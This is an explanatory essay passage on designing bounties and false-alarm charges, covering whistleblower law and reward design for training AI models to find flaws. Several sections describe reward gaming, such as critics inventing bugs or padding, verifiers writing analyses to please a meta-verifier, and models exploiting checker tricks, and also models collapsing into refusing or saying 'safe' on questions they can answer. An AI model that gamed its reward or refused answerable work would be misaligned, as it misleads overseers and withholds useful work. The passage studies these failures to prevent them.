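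The programme can also pay on an early sign that a flag is right, such as a maintainer accepting a reported software flaw. This brings payment forward by months, but acceptance depends on what the maintainer believes and has had time to read. Half of the new flaws reported in the *RECEIPT* study had not yet been accepted. Before relying on acceptance, a programme should follow a sample of both accepted and unaccepted flags to see how many of each turn out to be real.

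### Delayed outcomes in AI training

Waiting for a reward doesn't weaken the incentive for a model in training. Some RL methods discount delayed rewards, but they count the steps between an action and its reward within one attempt, not the months that pass. However, the reward arrives too late to be of much use. If each update takes ten minutes, the 400 training steps in Zhang's experiment would take less than three days, while a software project might need three months to confirm a flaw.

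By the time the score arrives, the model has changed and might never give the same answer. Developers can correct for this by weighting the score by how much more or less likely the current model is to produce that answer than the old one was. The weights become extreme for long answers. If the current model is 1% more likely to choose each token in a 1,000-token answer, the weight is about 21,000, and if it is 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. Capping the weights keeps training stable but makes the correction less accurate.

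It's also hard to tell which steps contributed to the result. An AI agent might read 200 files and run 50 tests before reporting a flaw, and receive a single score for all of it. The simplest method reinforces every step equally, including the useless ones. Over many scored attempts, useless steps should appear in failures about as often as in successes, so the rewards and penalties for them tend to cancel out, but there are rarely enough scored attempts when confirmation is slow.

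Developers therefore often train a second model, the checker, to predict the slow outcome. They collect old flags whose results they know, train the checker to estimate the chance that each was right, and use its estimates for new flags as the reward. The checker can score a flag in seconds and can also score intermediate steps. But it was trained on flags from earlier reporters, and the model being rewarded will produce different ones. If the checker gives high scores to some false alarms, the model will be rewarded for producing them.

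Developers can periodically compare the checker's ratings with the slow outcomes to keep it accurate. Suppose they take a random sample of 200 new flags that it rated at 80%, and 120 prove to be right. They can then treat a rating of 80% as 60%, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. This corrects the average but doesn't help the checker separate the 120 right flags from the 80 wrong ones. For that, developers have to retrain it on the new results. They should also sample flags with low ratings, or they won't find out which real cases it rejects.

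*DeepSeekMath-V2* used a similar approach for mathematical proofs. As the proof-writing model improved, Shao and colleagues used extra computing to judge new proofs that were hard to check, then retrained the checker on those judgements. This didn't require months of waiting, so they could repeat it while the proof-writing model was still improving. When the true outcome takes a year to arrive, each correction is based on flags from a year-old version of the model.

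Unfinished cases can also distort the comparison. After three months, developers know the results only for flags that someone resolved quickly, which may be the easiest or most serious ones. Counting the rest as false alarms would teach the checker to reject real flaws in slow-moving projects. It is fairer to give every sampled flag the same time to be resolved and label those still open as unknown. A programme can also send some open cases to an expert, so that the checker learns from difficult flags as well as quick ones.

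## Keeping honest reporters from staying silent

The reporting thresholds in earlier sections apply to someone who cares only about the average payment, trusts the checker and can afford to pay the charge. Few people are like that, so a charge that is right on average can still deter reporters the programme needs.

### Why people refuse a good bet

Suppose a programme pays a $1,000 bounty and charges $350 for a false alarm. A reporter has noticed something odd in a program and thinks there is a 30% chance that it is a real flaw. Ignoring the small cost of preparing the flag, the average gain from sending it is:

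0.3 × $1,000 − 0.7 × $350 = $55

Many people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, which economists call loss aversion. If this reporter is mildly averse, so that losing a dollar hurts one and a half times as much as winning a dollar pleases, the same bet feels like this:

0.3 × $1,000 − 1.5 × 0.7 × $350 = −$67.50

The reporter keeps quiet, so the programme loses a flag worth $2,500 on average if, as in the earlier example, a real find is worth $10,000 and a check costs $500.

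The table shows how sure a reporter must be before sending a flag for a $1,000 bounty.

| Charge | Losses count the same as gains | Losses count 1.5 times | Losses count twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $52 | 5% | 7% | 9% |
| $350 | 26% | 34% | 41% |
| $1,000 | 50% | 60% | 67% |

With the $52 charge, loss aversion only holds back flags close to the threshold. A programme that knew its reporters weighed losses 1.5 times as heavily as gains could restore the 5% threshold by cutting the charge to about $35. Reporters without loss aversion would then send flags with as little as a 3.4% chance of being right, and the programme would lose up to $160 on each flag below 5%.

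People with little money have more reason to refuse such a bet. Economists often assume that people care about the percentage change in their savings. On that assumption, the 30% bet with the $350 charge is worth taking for someone with more than about $3,100 in savings. Someone with $500 would have to be 52% sure for the bet to be worth taking.

Distrust of the checker has a similar effect. A reporter who expects the checker to reject four in ten of their correct flags expects an 18% chance of earning the bounty instead of 30%, and an average loss of $107. Even if the checker is fair, this belief can keep the reporter silent. Explaining rejections and letting someone other than the checker hear appeals may therefore bring in flags that a larger bounty would not.

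Silence may do the most harm when the evidence is weak but the possible problem is grave. Under these terms, a nurse who sees a 2% chance that a batch of medicine is contaminated would lose $323 on average by reporting it, even though any hospital would want to know.

### Mistaken, careless and knowingly false reports

A mistaken reporter had reasonable grounds but was wrong. A careless one skipped an easy check or had no real grounds, and a dishonest one made up the evidence. If the programme records all three as "rejected" and charges them the same amount, a charge large enough to deter dishonest reporters will also frighten honest ones.

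A heavy penalty for fabrication does honest people little harm if the programme can identify who fabricated. But proving what someone knew is slow and expensive, so most rules rely on evidence that is easier to observe, such as how badly the claim failed, how often the person's earlier claims failed and whether they ignored a warning.

Classical Athens, where private citizens brought public prosecutions, used the size of the defeat to decide whether to punish a losing prosecutor. *The Penalty for Frivolous Prosecutions in Athenian Law* (Harris, 1999) describes a fine of 1,000 drachmas for a prosecutor who won less than a fifth of the jurors' votes. The prosecutor also lost the right to bring further public charges. With a jury of 501, a prosecutor who lost by 300 votes to 201 paid nothing, while one who won only 100 votes paid the full fine.

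The penalty also applied to prosecutors who dropped their cases. In an ancient court speech, available in the online library Perseus, the speaker says the law was meant to stop people from bringing baseless charges or profiting from them. He accuses a man named Theocrines of denouncing a shipowner and then taking money to drop the case.

A jury's vote measures how persuasive a case was, which is only a rough guide to the prosecutor's honesty. A clever liar could win a fifth of the votes while an honest but clumsy speaker fell short. The fixed fine was well over a year's pay for a labourer but a modest sum for a rich man. The Center for Hellenic Studies' *Discussion Series* considers the Athenian measures fairly moderate, and none of them could completely stop a creative litigant.

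Historians disagree about how strictly Athens enforced the rule. Mogens Hansen counted at least 15 prosecutors who withdrew public cases without punishment and only four who received the penalty. Harris replies that several of the 15 hadn't withdrawn a case. They also disagree about the scope of the ban, which Hansen thinks covered only charges of the same type.

Athens made exceptions too. In *On The Estate Of Pyrrhus*, a speech from the fourth century BC, Isaeus (1927, English translation) notes that people who made denunciations to the archon, a senior official, paid no court fees and risked no fine even if they failed to win a single vote. These cases protected orphans and heiresses, who could not easily go to court themselves, so silence would have been especially harmful.

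Someone who claimed that a person held as a slave was really free had no such protection. According to Harris, if the claim failed, the claimant owed the owner 500 drachmas and the treasury another 500. That must have discouraged people from speaking up for anyone whose freedom was hard to prove.

### Warnings before penalties

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.21F-8 Eligibility and forms*, the SEC may permanently bar someone who makes three or more award applications that it finds frivolous or without a plausible link to the case. For each of the first three such applications, the SEC must warn the applicant, who can withdraw the application within 30 days so that it doesn't count toward a bar.

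Lies fall under a separate provision. One materially false statement, made knowingly and with intent to mislead, can be enough for a permanent bar.

The right to withdraw lets an honest person correct a mistake easily, but others can abuse it. In one order, the SEC barred a claimant who had filed hundreds of applications and made a habit of withdrawing and resubmitting them. When the SEC announced a group of bars, it said it had repeatedly warned the people it barred.

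The three-application rule covers claims for money, which people make after a successful enforcement action. It doesn't count tips that turn out to be wrong. This protects nervous whistleblowers, but it leaves the SEC with little defence against people who send careless tips in bulk.

If someone frequently sends an online platform manifestly unfounded notices of illegal content, Article 23 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires the platform to stop processing that person's notices for a reasonable time. The platform must first give a warning, then consider the number of unfounded notices, their share of all the person's notices, how serious the misuse is and, where possible, the person's intent.

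The share of unfounded notices matters because a raw count would penalise the most active reporters. Someone with 20 unfounded notices out of 1,000 is probably more useful than someone with 20 out of 25. The word "manifestly" also protects people whose notices were wrong but arguable.

People who send notices have to state that they believe the notices are accurate. If they take a dispute about a notice to an independent settlement body and lose, they don't have to pay the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith.

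The Act is stricter with "trusted flaggers", expert organisations whose notices get priority. They can lose that status for sending many notices that are merely imprecise, inaccurate or poorly supported. A bounty programme could likewise require greater accuracy from reporters who want faster checks than from everyone else.

| Rule | Honest mistake | Carelessness | Knowing falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
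| Athens | No penalty with a fifth of the votes | Fine and ban if the vote is low enough | The same test as for carelessness |
| SEC | No penalty for a wrong tip | Possible permanent bar after three frivolous award applications | Possible permanent bar after one |
| EU | No penalty unless notices are often manifestly unfounded | Temporary suspension after a warning | The same suspension, with intention taken into account |

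### When larger rewards need larger penalties

Economists who study whistleblowing have worked out how large the penalty for a false report has to be. In the model by Buccirossi and colleagues, an employee knows whether the firm has broken the law and cares only about the average payoff. A court can convict an innocent firm or acquit a guilty one, but each error happens less than half the time. An employee who reports the firm gets a reward if the court convicts and pays a penalty if it acquits.

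A good scheme makes it profitable to report a guilty firm and unprofitable to accuse an innocent one. When the firm can't retaliate, setting the sanction equal to the reward always achieves this. If retaliation costs the employee an amount P, the reward has to be larger, and one combination that works is:

reward = sanction + 2 × P

Many other combinations work. In this table, the court convicts 10% of innocent firms and acquits 30% of guilty ones, and retaliation costs the employee $200,000.

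| Reward | Smallest sanction that deters false reports | Largest sanction at which true reports still pay |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | None needed | None; a true report loses money anyway |
| $500,000 | None needed | $500,000 |
| $1 million | None needed | $1.7 million |
| $5 million | $333,000 | $11 million |
| $10 million | $889,000 | $22.7 million |

If the reward is below $2 million, fear of retaliation is enough to deter liars without any sanction. Larger rewards make lying worthwhile unless sanctions also rise, by about $111,000 for each $1 million of reward above $2 million.

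The model assumes that employees know whether their firm is guilty, so it doesn't cover those who are unsure and could make an honest mistake. If the reward and the sanction are $1 million each and there is no retaliation, an employee who is 50% sure that the firm is guilty would see a 40% chance of a conviction and lose $200,000 on average by reporting. This scheme meets the model's criteria, but nobody who is less than two-thirds sure would come forward under it.

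Buccirossi and colleagues later add a second trial, held if the firm is acquitted, to decide whether the employee made up the accusation. If this trial catches 80% of fabricators and wrongly punishes 5% of honest employees, the honest employee who is 50% sure gains $370,000 on average, while a fabricator loses $620,000. Separating lies from mistakes lets the programme keep a heavy sanction without deterring unsure employees from reporting.

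This doesn't stop careless reports, though. Someone who accuses an innocent firm on a hunch, without inventing anything, would gain $55,000 on average, because the first court sometimes convicts by mistake and the second rarely punishes the accuser. A programme that punishes only fabrication needs another rule for baseless claims, such as a small charge or a limit on repeat claims.

Givati's *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016) studies how large the reward should be when reporting has a personal cost and rewards may attract false reports. The best reward doesn't always rise with the personal cost, probably because, beyond some point, a reward large enough to compensate the whistleblower would attract too many false reports. Givati's *Of snitches and riches* (2018) finds that the reward may even need to be larger when false reports are more likely to succeed. As Buccirossi and colleagues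 point out, the 2016 model doesn't let courts punish a fraudulent report, so the size of the reward has to both encourage honest reports and discourage false ones.

### Other reasons for silence

A reward may not be enough if the accused can tell who reported them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* models an authority that relies on a monitor's messages to decide when to intervene, and a wrongdoer who threatens to retaliate against the monitor if the authority intervenes. If interventions follow the messages too closely, the monitor stops reporting.

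If an inspector visits only after a complaint, the visit reveals that somebody complained. In a workshop with one employee, the owner knows who it was. Suppose instead that the inspector visits after 60% of complaints and also makes random visits to 20% of workshops without one. An owner who initially thought there was a 25% chance of a complaint would raise that estimate only to 50% after a visit. The drawback is that the inspector ignores some complaints and visits some workshops where nobody has complained. Random checks of unflagged items, which programmes can use to estimate misses, could similarly make it harder to tell whether somebody made a report.

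Very large rewards can also keep managers silent. The McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes a model in which a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who could fix it or report it outside the firm. If the reward for reporting outside the firm is too large, the manager doesn't tell the worker, and serious problems can go unresolved.

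That argument supports moderate rewards where managers are mostly honest and want problems fixed. Buccirossi and colleagues consider the case where top managers are the wrongdoers. An employee who complains internally then warns them, and they can buy the employee's silence with a promotion or a bribe. Buccirossi and colleagues therefore oppose requiring people to report internally before they can claim a reward.

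Even protection from dismissal can tempt people to lie. Buccirossi and colleagues discuss a model by Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider in which underperforming workers file false complaints to delay losing their jobs. The model suggests that protection should start only after a court has ruled on the complaint. Buccirossi and colleagues object that a ruling can take years, during which the firm could retaliate against an honest employee.

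### Evidence that rewards bring people forward

Laboratory experiments support the claim that people are more willing to report wrongdoing when they are paid for it. In a 2013 tax-evasion experiment by Breuer, summarised by Buccirossi and colleagues, larger rewards made participants more willing to report others, with little sign that payment displaced their other motives. Participants expected more reporting and evaded less tax. Stikeleather found that employees in a simulated company reported theft by colleagues significantly more often when they could earn a reward.

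Experiments on price-fixing had more mixed results. In one by Apesteguia, Dufwenberg and Selten, bonuses produced the most whistleblowing but did not lower prices compared with having no incentives. In a repeated version by Bigoni and colleagues, participants had more chances to learn, and rewards made price-fixing agreements increasingly unstable.

These results concern how often people report wrongdoing and how often others commit it. They are weak evidence about false accusations, because a participant who sees a theft on a screen doesn't have to interpret ambiguous evidence. A laboratory also can't reproduce the fear of losing a career.

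Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 41% of the frauds to light in industries where the False Claims Act offers rewards, such as health care, compared with 14% elsewhere. These industries also differ in other ways, which may explain part of the gap, and a study of known frauds doesn't measure how many false reports employees made.

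### When a wrong report should cost nothing

The campaigns against smallpox and Guinea worm, a parasite people catch from contaminated drinking water, charged nothing at all for a wrong rumour. They offered money for a confirmed case and aimed to investigate every rumour. In 1978, a year after the last known natural case of smallpox, the World Health Organization offered $1,000 for a report of another, but nobody ever earned it. Guinea worm infected about 3.5 million people in 1986 but fewer than 20 a year between 2021 and 2024.

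The threshold formula shows why this design makes sense. Suppose it costs $50 to send a health worker to examine a patient, and a missed case leads to an outbreak that costs $1 million to stop. A rumour is then worth checking if it has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of being right. With a $1,000 reward, the charge for a false alarm that matches this threshold would be only five cents.

Even that ignores the reporter's own effort. If going to the clinic takes a dollar's worth of time, the formula gives a charge of about minus 95 cents, which means the programme should pay the reporter about 95 cents for bringing in a wrong rumour. Nobody would profit by inventing one, because the payment is less than the value of the time the trip takes.

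Faking a case is also hard, because a health worker can examine the patient and a laboratory can test a sample. A software company can use this approach much less freely while each check takes an engineer's time. It could use it for flaws that an automatic test can confirm with little effort, or for a category of flaw so dangerous that missing one would be worse than running thousands of checks.

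### Britain's objections to paying informants

Britain long resisted rewards for financial whistleblowers. *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014), a note to Parliament by the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, sets out the case against such rewards. The two regulators feared that rewards would attract malicious or speculative reports and damage innocent people's reputations. Someone might even lure others into a crime in order to report it. Courts might distrust a witness who stood to gain from a conviction, and large payments to well-paid bankers for doing what was arguably their duty would look bad to the public.

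The regulators also doubted that rewards would work. After visiting American agencies, they concluded that none had seen a significant increase in the number or quality of reports. Fewer than 1% of British whistleblowing cases led to a financial penalty, so a reward paid out of penalties would have gone to almost no whistleblowers. Reports to the FCA had already risen by 55% in 2012 and 42% in 2013 without rewards. The regulators said that whistleblowers would rather have better protection for everyone than large payments for a few.

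Buccirossi and colleagues reply that the note overlooked published evidence, including the study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, which had circulated since 2007. They argue that laws against perjury and defamation can deter malicious reports. They accept that courts may demand stronger proof when an informant stands to gain. But in a price-fixing case, the authorities could reward one innocent informant for revealing the scheme and rely on unpaid members of the cartel to testify.

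The regulators were wrong to say there was no evidence, but their doubts about quality were more reasonable. A rise in the number of tips doesn't show that the tips are good, since two people sent almost half of the SEC's tips in 2025. The point about the 1% is also strong, because someone who risks a career for a reward needs a realistic chance of receiving it.

Britain has since changed course. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, published details of a new reward scheme in November 2025. According to Investment International's *HMRC homes in on tax evaders with launch of reward scheme*, people whose information helps collect at least £1.5 million in tax can receive 15% to 30% of that tax. The Competition and Markets Authority pays up to £250,000 for reports of price-fixing and similar agreements, as Legal 500's *Long Anticipated Whistleblower Incentive Reforms Subject To Consultation*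 (2026) notes.

The tax scheme still gives cautious people reasons to stay silent. HMRC has discretion over whether to pay, and anonymous informants get nothing. HMRC also tells people not to look for further evidence before reporting. This may protect them and the investigation, but it forces some to report while still unsure.

In October 2026 the British government proposed rewards for people who report economic crime to the Serious Fraud Office. Mayer Brown's *Eye On Economic Crime* (2026) explains that the money would come from the penalty paid by the convicted or settling company, once all appeals are over. Supporters of the scheme cite the more than 700 British nationals who have reported possible misconduct to American authorities since 2012. The consultation runs until 8 January 2027, and the government has not yet proposed the size of the rewards.

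Solicitors Journal's *Paying for information* argues that many of the old objections still carry weight, especially the risk of malicious or speculative reports. The National Law Review's *Whistleblower bounties* warns that employees might present errors in their pay as financial crimes, and favors a minimum case size.

The consultation also asks whether to create two new crimes, one for knowingly making a false report and one for harassing or intimidating a whistleblower. The first would not cover honest mistakes. But a frightened employee may not trust a prosecutor to tell a mistake from a lie, so the scheme would have to make that protection clear before anyone reports.

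## Building the reward into AI training

A developer can write the bounty and the false-alarm charge directly into an RL reward function, adding points for a confirmed detection and deducting them for a false alarm. This avoids several problems of human programmes. The developer can always deduct the full charge, so there is no need for deposits and no risk of unpaid debts. RL also optimises the average score, so the risk of a large loss doesn't discourage the model from making reports that gain points on average.

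Other problems get worse because a model in training submits far more answers than a person does. A bounty hunter might send a few dozen reports a year. In *VULPO*, Li and colleagues scored eight answers to each of 32 pieces of code at every training step, so 400 such steps would produce 102,400 answers. If one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that the checker always accepts, training rewards the trick about 100 times, and more often as the model learns to use it.

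A model also learns only from what it tries. A person can read a programme's rules and look for something new, but a model is never rewarded for a kind of search it never attempts. Someone who loses money on a doubtful flag can be more careful with similar ones, but each training update changes the whole model, so a penalty on one item can make it less likely to flag quite different items.

### Critics that invent errors

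*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early model trained to find mistakes in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, much like the planted cases described earlier, then ranked critiques of the code. They noted whether each critique caught the inserted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, and whether it included invented bugs or nitpicks.

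Longer critiques caught more bugs but also invented more. A score that counted only the bugs caught would therefore reward padding, just as a bounty with no charge for false alarms rewards guessing.

A reward that looks only at the final verdict leaves invented errors uncharged. Shao and colleagues dealt with this in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, which trains one model, the verifier, to check the proofs that another writes. Mathematicians first scored a set of proofs at 1 for complete, 0.5 for sound with minor errors and 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier then had to list the problems in each proof and give a score of its own. Its reward was:

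format × (1 − the gap between its score and the experts' score)

The format term is 1 if the answer follows the required layout and 0 otherwise. This formula does not depend on the listed problems, so an answer with invented problems could earn full reward.

To close the gap, the mathematicians also rated the verifier's analyses, judging whether the claimed problems existed and whether they justified the score. Shao and colleagues trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to rate analyses in the same way, and multiplied the reward by its rating. The table shows why multiplying was a good choice. It assumes a proof that deserves 0.5, and a meta-verifier that gives 1 for a real flaw and 0 for an invented one.

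| Verifier's answer | Reward for the score alone | Average of score and rating | Score multiplied by rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right score, real flaw | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right score, invented flaw | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Score of 0, real flaw | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

With an average, an invented flaw would still earn half the reward.

The average quality of the analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier's ratings were also part of the reward, so some of the gain could come from the verifier learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly. Shao and colleagues later used both models to label new proofs automatically and found that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments. This is reassuring, but expert ratings of the analyses before and after the change would be better evidence.

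They also rewarded the proof-writing model for judging its own work honestly. The model wrote a proof and then an analysis of it, with 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for the analysis. A worthless proof can earn 0.24 if the model correctly scores it at 0, but it earns nothing if the model calls it perfect. The model still earns more on average by making a real attempt than by failing deliberately. If an attempt has chance p of producing a perfect proof and otherwise produces a worthless one, the model can score its work at 0 either way and average 0.24 + 0.52p, compared with 0.24 for deliberate failure.

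### How often the verdict is right and the reason wrong

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scoring only the verdict overstates a verifier's ability. Experts marked the errors in 888 model-written proofs, and 11 AI models judged the same proofs. When a rejection counted only if the stated reason was also right, the share of bad proofs correctly rejected fell by 12.3 percentage points on average. For GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, the share fell from 73% to 55% at the highest reasoning setting.

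They also trained their own verifier and tested it on 94 proofs held back from training. Each row of the table adds a change to the row above, except that the reward for the reason replaces the reward for the verdict alone.

| Training or use | Valid proofs accepted | Bad proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| RL with a reward for the right verdict | 65.5% | 67.3% |
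| RL with a reward for the right reason too | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| More difficult proofs marked by experts | 56.8% | 79.8% |
| Repaired proofs added as valid examples | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Accepting a proof only if eight checks all pass it | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding the verifier for the reason behind its verdict improved its rejection of bad proofs by 4.8 points, even when only the verdict was scored. That is only a few of the 94 proofs. The balance of the training data mattered more. Most of the difficult proofs that experts marked were bad, and training on them made the verifier reject too many valid proofs until Kong and colleagues added about 1,200 repaired proofs.

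Their reward had an advantage over the one in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, because the model that rated each reason could compare it with the experts' notes. With those notes, the model agreed with human raters 96.7% of the time.

### Training models to find software flaws

Software flaws offer a similar choice between rewarding the verdict and rewarding the cause. The collapse into "safe" in *From SFT to RL* came from something in between, a reward of +1 for naming the right type of flaw and −1 for any error. Write p for the chance that a piece of code is flawed, and s for the chance that the model names the right type if it is. If any flag on safe code counts as an error, flagging earns 2ps − 1 on average and saying "safe" earns 1 − 2p. Flagging therefore pays only when:

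p > 1 / (1 + s)

Li and colleagues sampled answers from the model before any training on flaws. In 138 of these answers, the model correctly called flawed code flawed, but it named the right type in only 16, so s is about 12%. Such a model would have to be 90% sure that the code was flawed before a flag was worth raising.

In *VULPO*, Li and colleagues gave a judge model the published description of each flaw and its repair. The model being trained loses 0.4 points for a wrong verdict. A right verdict earns 0.4, plus up to 0.2 for locating the relevant code and up to 0.4 for explaining the cause. A lucky guess can therefore earn 0.4 points out of a maximum of 1.

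This still leaves "safe" as the easier answer, so the researchers gave more weight to rewards and penalties on flawed code. They also gave more weight to items the model rarely got right. The table shows the share of code pairs in which the model judged both versions correctly.

| Extra weight | One attempt per pair | At least one success in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 44.9% |
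| On flawed code | 20.6% | 47.2% |
| On difficult items | 20.1% | 46.2% |
| On both | 22.6% | 53.9% |

With one attempt per pair, each weight alone added less than a point, which could be chance, but using both added 2.7 points. Too much weight on flawed code made the results worse.

The choice of judge also mattered. On 400 answers that people had checked, GPT-4.1 mini, an older and cheaper model, was wrong 59 times, usually because it accepted an answer that named a plausible type of flaw but gave faulty reasoning for it. GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers used as the judge in training, was wrong once. When a different company's model graded the trained model, the score fell only from 22.6% to 22.3%. The trained model had probably not just learned what its own judge tends to accept, although both judges could make the same mistakes.

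*Graph Is the Verifier* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does not use a judge model. It builds a map of each program that records which functions call which and how data moves between them, and it numbers every element. The model being trained searches the map, gives its verdict and cites the numbers of the elements that support it. An automatic check compares these with the elements that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, cited for the same code. The verdict is worth 60% of the reward, the evidence 20% and the type of flaw 20%.

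| Training | Pairs judged correctly | Searches per item |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 0 |
| Worked examples | 26.4% | 7.6 |
| Then RL with a reward for the verdict | 27.7% | 5.6 |
| The same, plus the type of flaw | 28.9% | 4.6 |
| The same, plus the evidence | 37.8% | 4.3 |

A reward for the verdict alone added little to what the model had learned from examples. It also led the model to call both versions flawed in 31.7% of pairs, compared with 19.0% under the full reward, which is the opposite of the fault in *From SFT to RL*. Answering "always flawed" or "always safe" is right half the time on balanced pairs, so a model can probably drift toward either answer.

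Under the evidence reward, a model loses points if it finds a valid line of evidence that differs from Claude's. The test set was small, about a tenth of 1,122 functions. When flaws were rare, with 16 harmless functions for every flawed one, the fully trained model caught 67% of the flaws, but only 11% of its flags were right.

The worked examples were essential. When Li, Zhang and colleagues started RL without them, the model never searched the map, so no search earned a reward.

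### Charging for wrong answers

None of these rewards lets the model decline to answer. A common way to allow this gives 1 point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know" and a charge of F for a wrong answer. With a bounty of 1 and no preparation cost, the earlier formula for the charge that gives a threshold t becomes:

F = t / (1 − t)

| Threshold | Charge for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 |
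| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that tests of language models should state the threshold in their instructions. They suggested 50%, 75% and 90%, with penalties of 1, 2 and 9. The penalty of 2 seems to be a slip, because it gives a threshold of 67%, not 75%. They would like the penalty to reflect the real harm of an error but consider this impractical for a general test, because the harm depends on how the model is used. This is easier in a programme that looks for one kind of flaw, because its designers can estimate the value of a find and the cost of a check.

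*TruthRL* (2025) trained a model with a reward that charged 1 point for a wrong answer. When wrong answers and "I don't know" both scored zero, the model almost stopped saying "I don't know", because a guess could only help. With the charge, it kept saying "I don't know". When reinforcement learning compares answers to the same question, the charge ranks "I don't know" above a wrong answer but below a right one. Training therefore made the model decline more often on questions it got wrong and less often on ones it could answer.

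### How models fall silent

The same reward can also make a model stop answering questions when it still has a lot to learn. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when many sets of answers contain only wrong answers and "I don't know". "I don't know" scores best in each of these sets. Once the model gives it every time, all the answers score the same and learning stops.

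Silence may even be the model's best choice at that moment. If its answers are right 10% of the time, and the reward and the charge are both 1 point, each answer loses 0.8 points on average. But training is supposed to raise that 10%, and it can't if the model stops answering. A developer could avoid this by starting with worked examples or adding the charge later.

Models can also stop answering questions they know well. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. They chose the mixture so that answering everything would lose points on average. The model first chose whether to answer or refuse.

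Within ten training steps, the model's typical chance of answering fell from nearly 100% to below 1% on a set of 500 easy questions. When the researchers forced it to answer these, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run without the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. So penalties on the hard questions had stopped it from answering the easy ones, because the same parts of the model control whether it answers either kind.

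Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't help a model that has nearly stopped answering. The penalty's pull toward the original model and the reward signal are both proportional to the chance of answering times the chance of refusing. That product is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only 0.001 when it answers one time in 1,000, so a nearly silent model gets almost no push in either direction. A larger model with 7 billion parameters stayed nearly silent for about 6,000 steps before it recovered.

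The reward curve can hide the problem from a developer, because the average reward can rise as the model stops finding anything. With a charge of 0.053 points per false alarm and a base rate of 1%, flagging everything loses about 0.042 points per item, while flagging nothing scores zero. The risk is particularly high in searches for rare cases, where flagging everything nearly always loses points.

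The experiments restricted the refusal to a single choice at the start of the answer and used a mixture designed to cause trouble, so they don't establish how often this happens in ordinary training. Developers can avoid the danger by making the model answer every question in training. Che and colleagues did this, had the model report its confidence, and applied the threshold only when the model was in use. On the small model, the share of questions above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The confidence came from a simple readout of the model's internal state, so the results may differ if the model states its confidence in words.

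Their reward resembles RLCR, described earlier, which combines correctness with a penalty based on stated confidence, but it gives 2 points for a right answer instead of 1. If a model honestly reports its chance p of being right, its average reward under RLCR is p², so improving from a 0% to a 1% chance of success adds only 0.0001 points. With the larger bonus, the average is p + p², and the same improvement adds about 0.01. A model learning to find rare flaws will often have a chance of success this low.

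### When normalisation changes the charge

The training method can also make a charge larger or smaller than intended. The common form of RL that compares several answers to the same problem subtracts their average score from each answer's score. The standard version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of their spread. This is called normalisation.

Suppose the model gives eight answers about one item, and only one of them raises a flag. The table shows the training signal for that flag.

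| Outcome | Score | After subtracting the average | After dividing by the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right flag | 1 | 0.875 | 2.65 |
| Wrong flag, charge of 0.053 | −0.053 | −0.046 | −2.65 |
| Wrong flag, charge of 1 | −1 | −0.875 | −2.65 |
| Wrong flag, charge of 9 | −9 | −7.875 | −2.65 |

Every charge now equals the bounty, so the threshold is 50% whatever the developer intended. For a programme that wants a 5% threshold, the charge is about 19 times too large and discourages flags with a 15% or 40% chance of being right. For one that wants a 90% threshold, it encourages too much guessing. Che and colleagues confirmed in a small experiment that charges of 1, 4 and 9 had the same effect when answers were rare. The size of the charge matters again once several of the eight answers raise flags.

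This may be part of why *TruthRL* avoided the problem, since its charge was already 1. The simplest fix is to leave out the division, as *VULPO* and *Graph Is the Verifier* do.

Subtracting the average reward can also weaken the encouragement for right answers. *TIAR* (2026) tested a reward that gives more credit for "I don't know" on harder questions. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and eight attempts produce one right answer, three wrong ones and four "I don't know"s. If "I don't know" scores 0, the average is −0.25 and the right answer is 1.25 above it. If "I don't know" scores 0.5, the average rises to 0 and the right answer is only 1 above it. Right answers therefore get less encouragement on the questions where they are rare. In the experiment, accuracy fell slightly, by 0.76%, with almost no gain in the quality of abstention.

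### Paying for flags against an easy alternative

The closest experiment to a bounty comes from Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*. They showed a model short Python programs, half of them with a bug. It could answer "buggy" and give an input that made the program fail, which a test could confirm, or answer "correct", which earned a smaller payment without any check. Write b for that payment, r for the bounty and p for the chance that the model's input works on a buggy program. Reporting the bug pays better on average when:

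p × r > b

One of the models produced a working input for 73.5% of the bugs it reported, so its bounty had to be at least 1.36 times the unchecked payment. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven settings, including logic puzzles and school maths. No run with a bounty above the threshold ended with the model giving up on honest answers.

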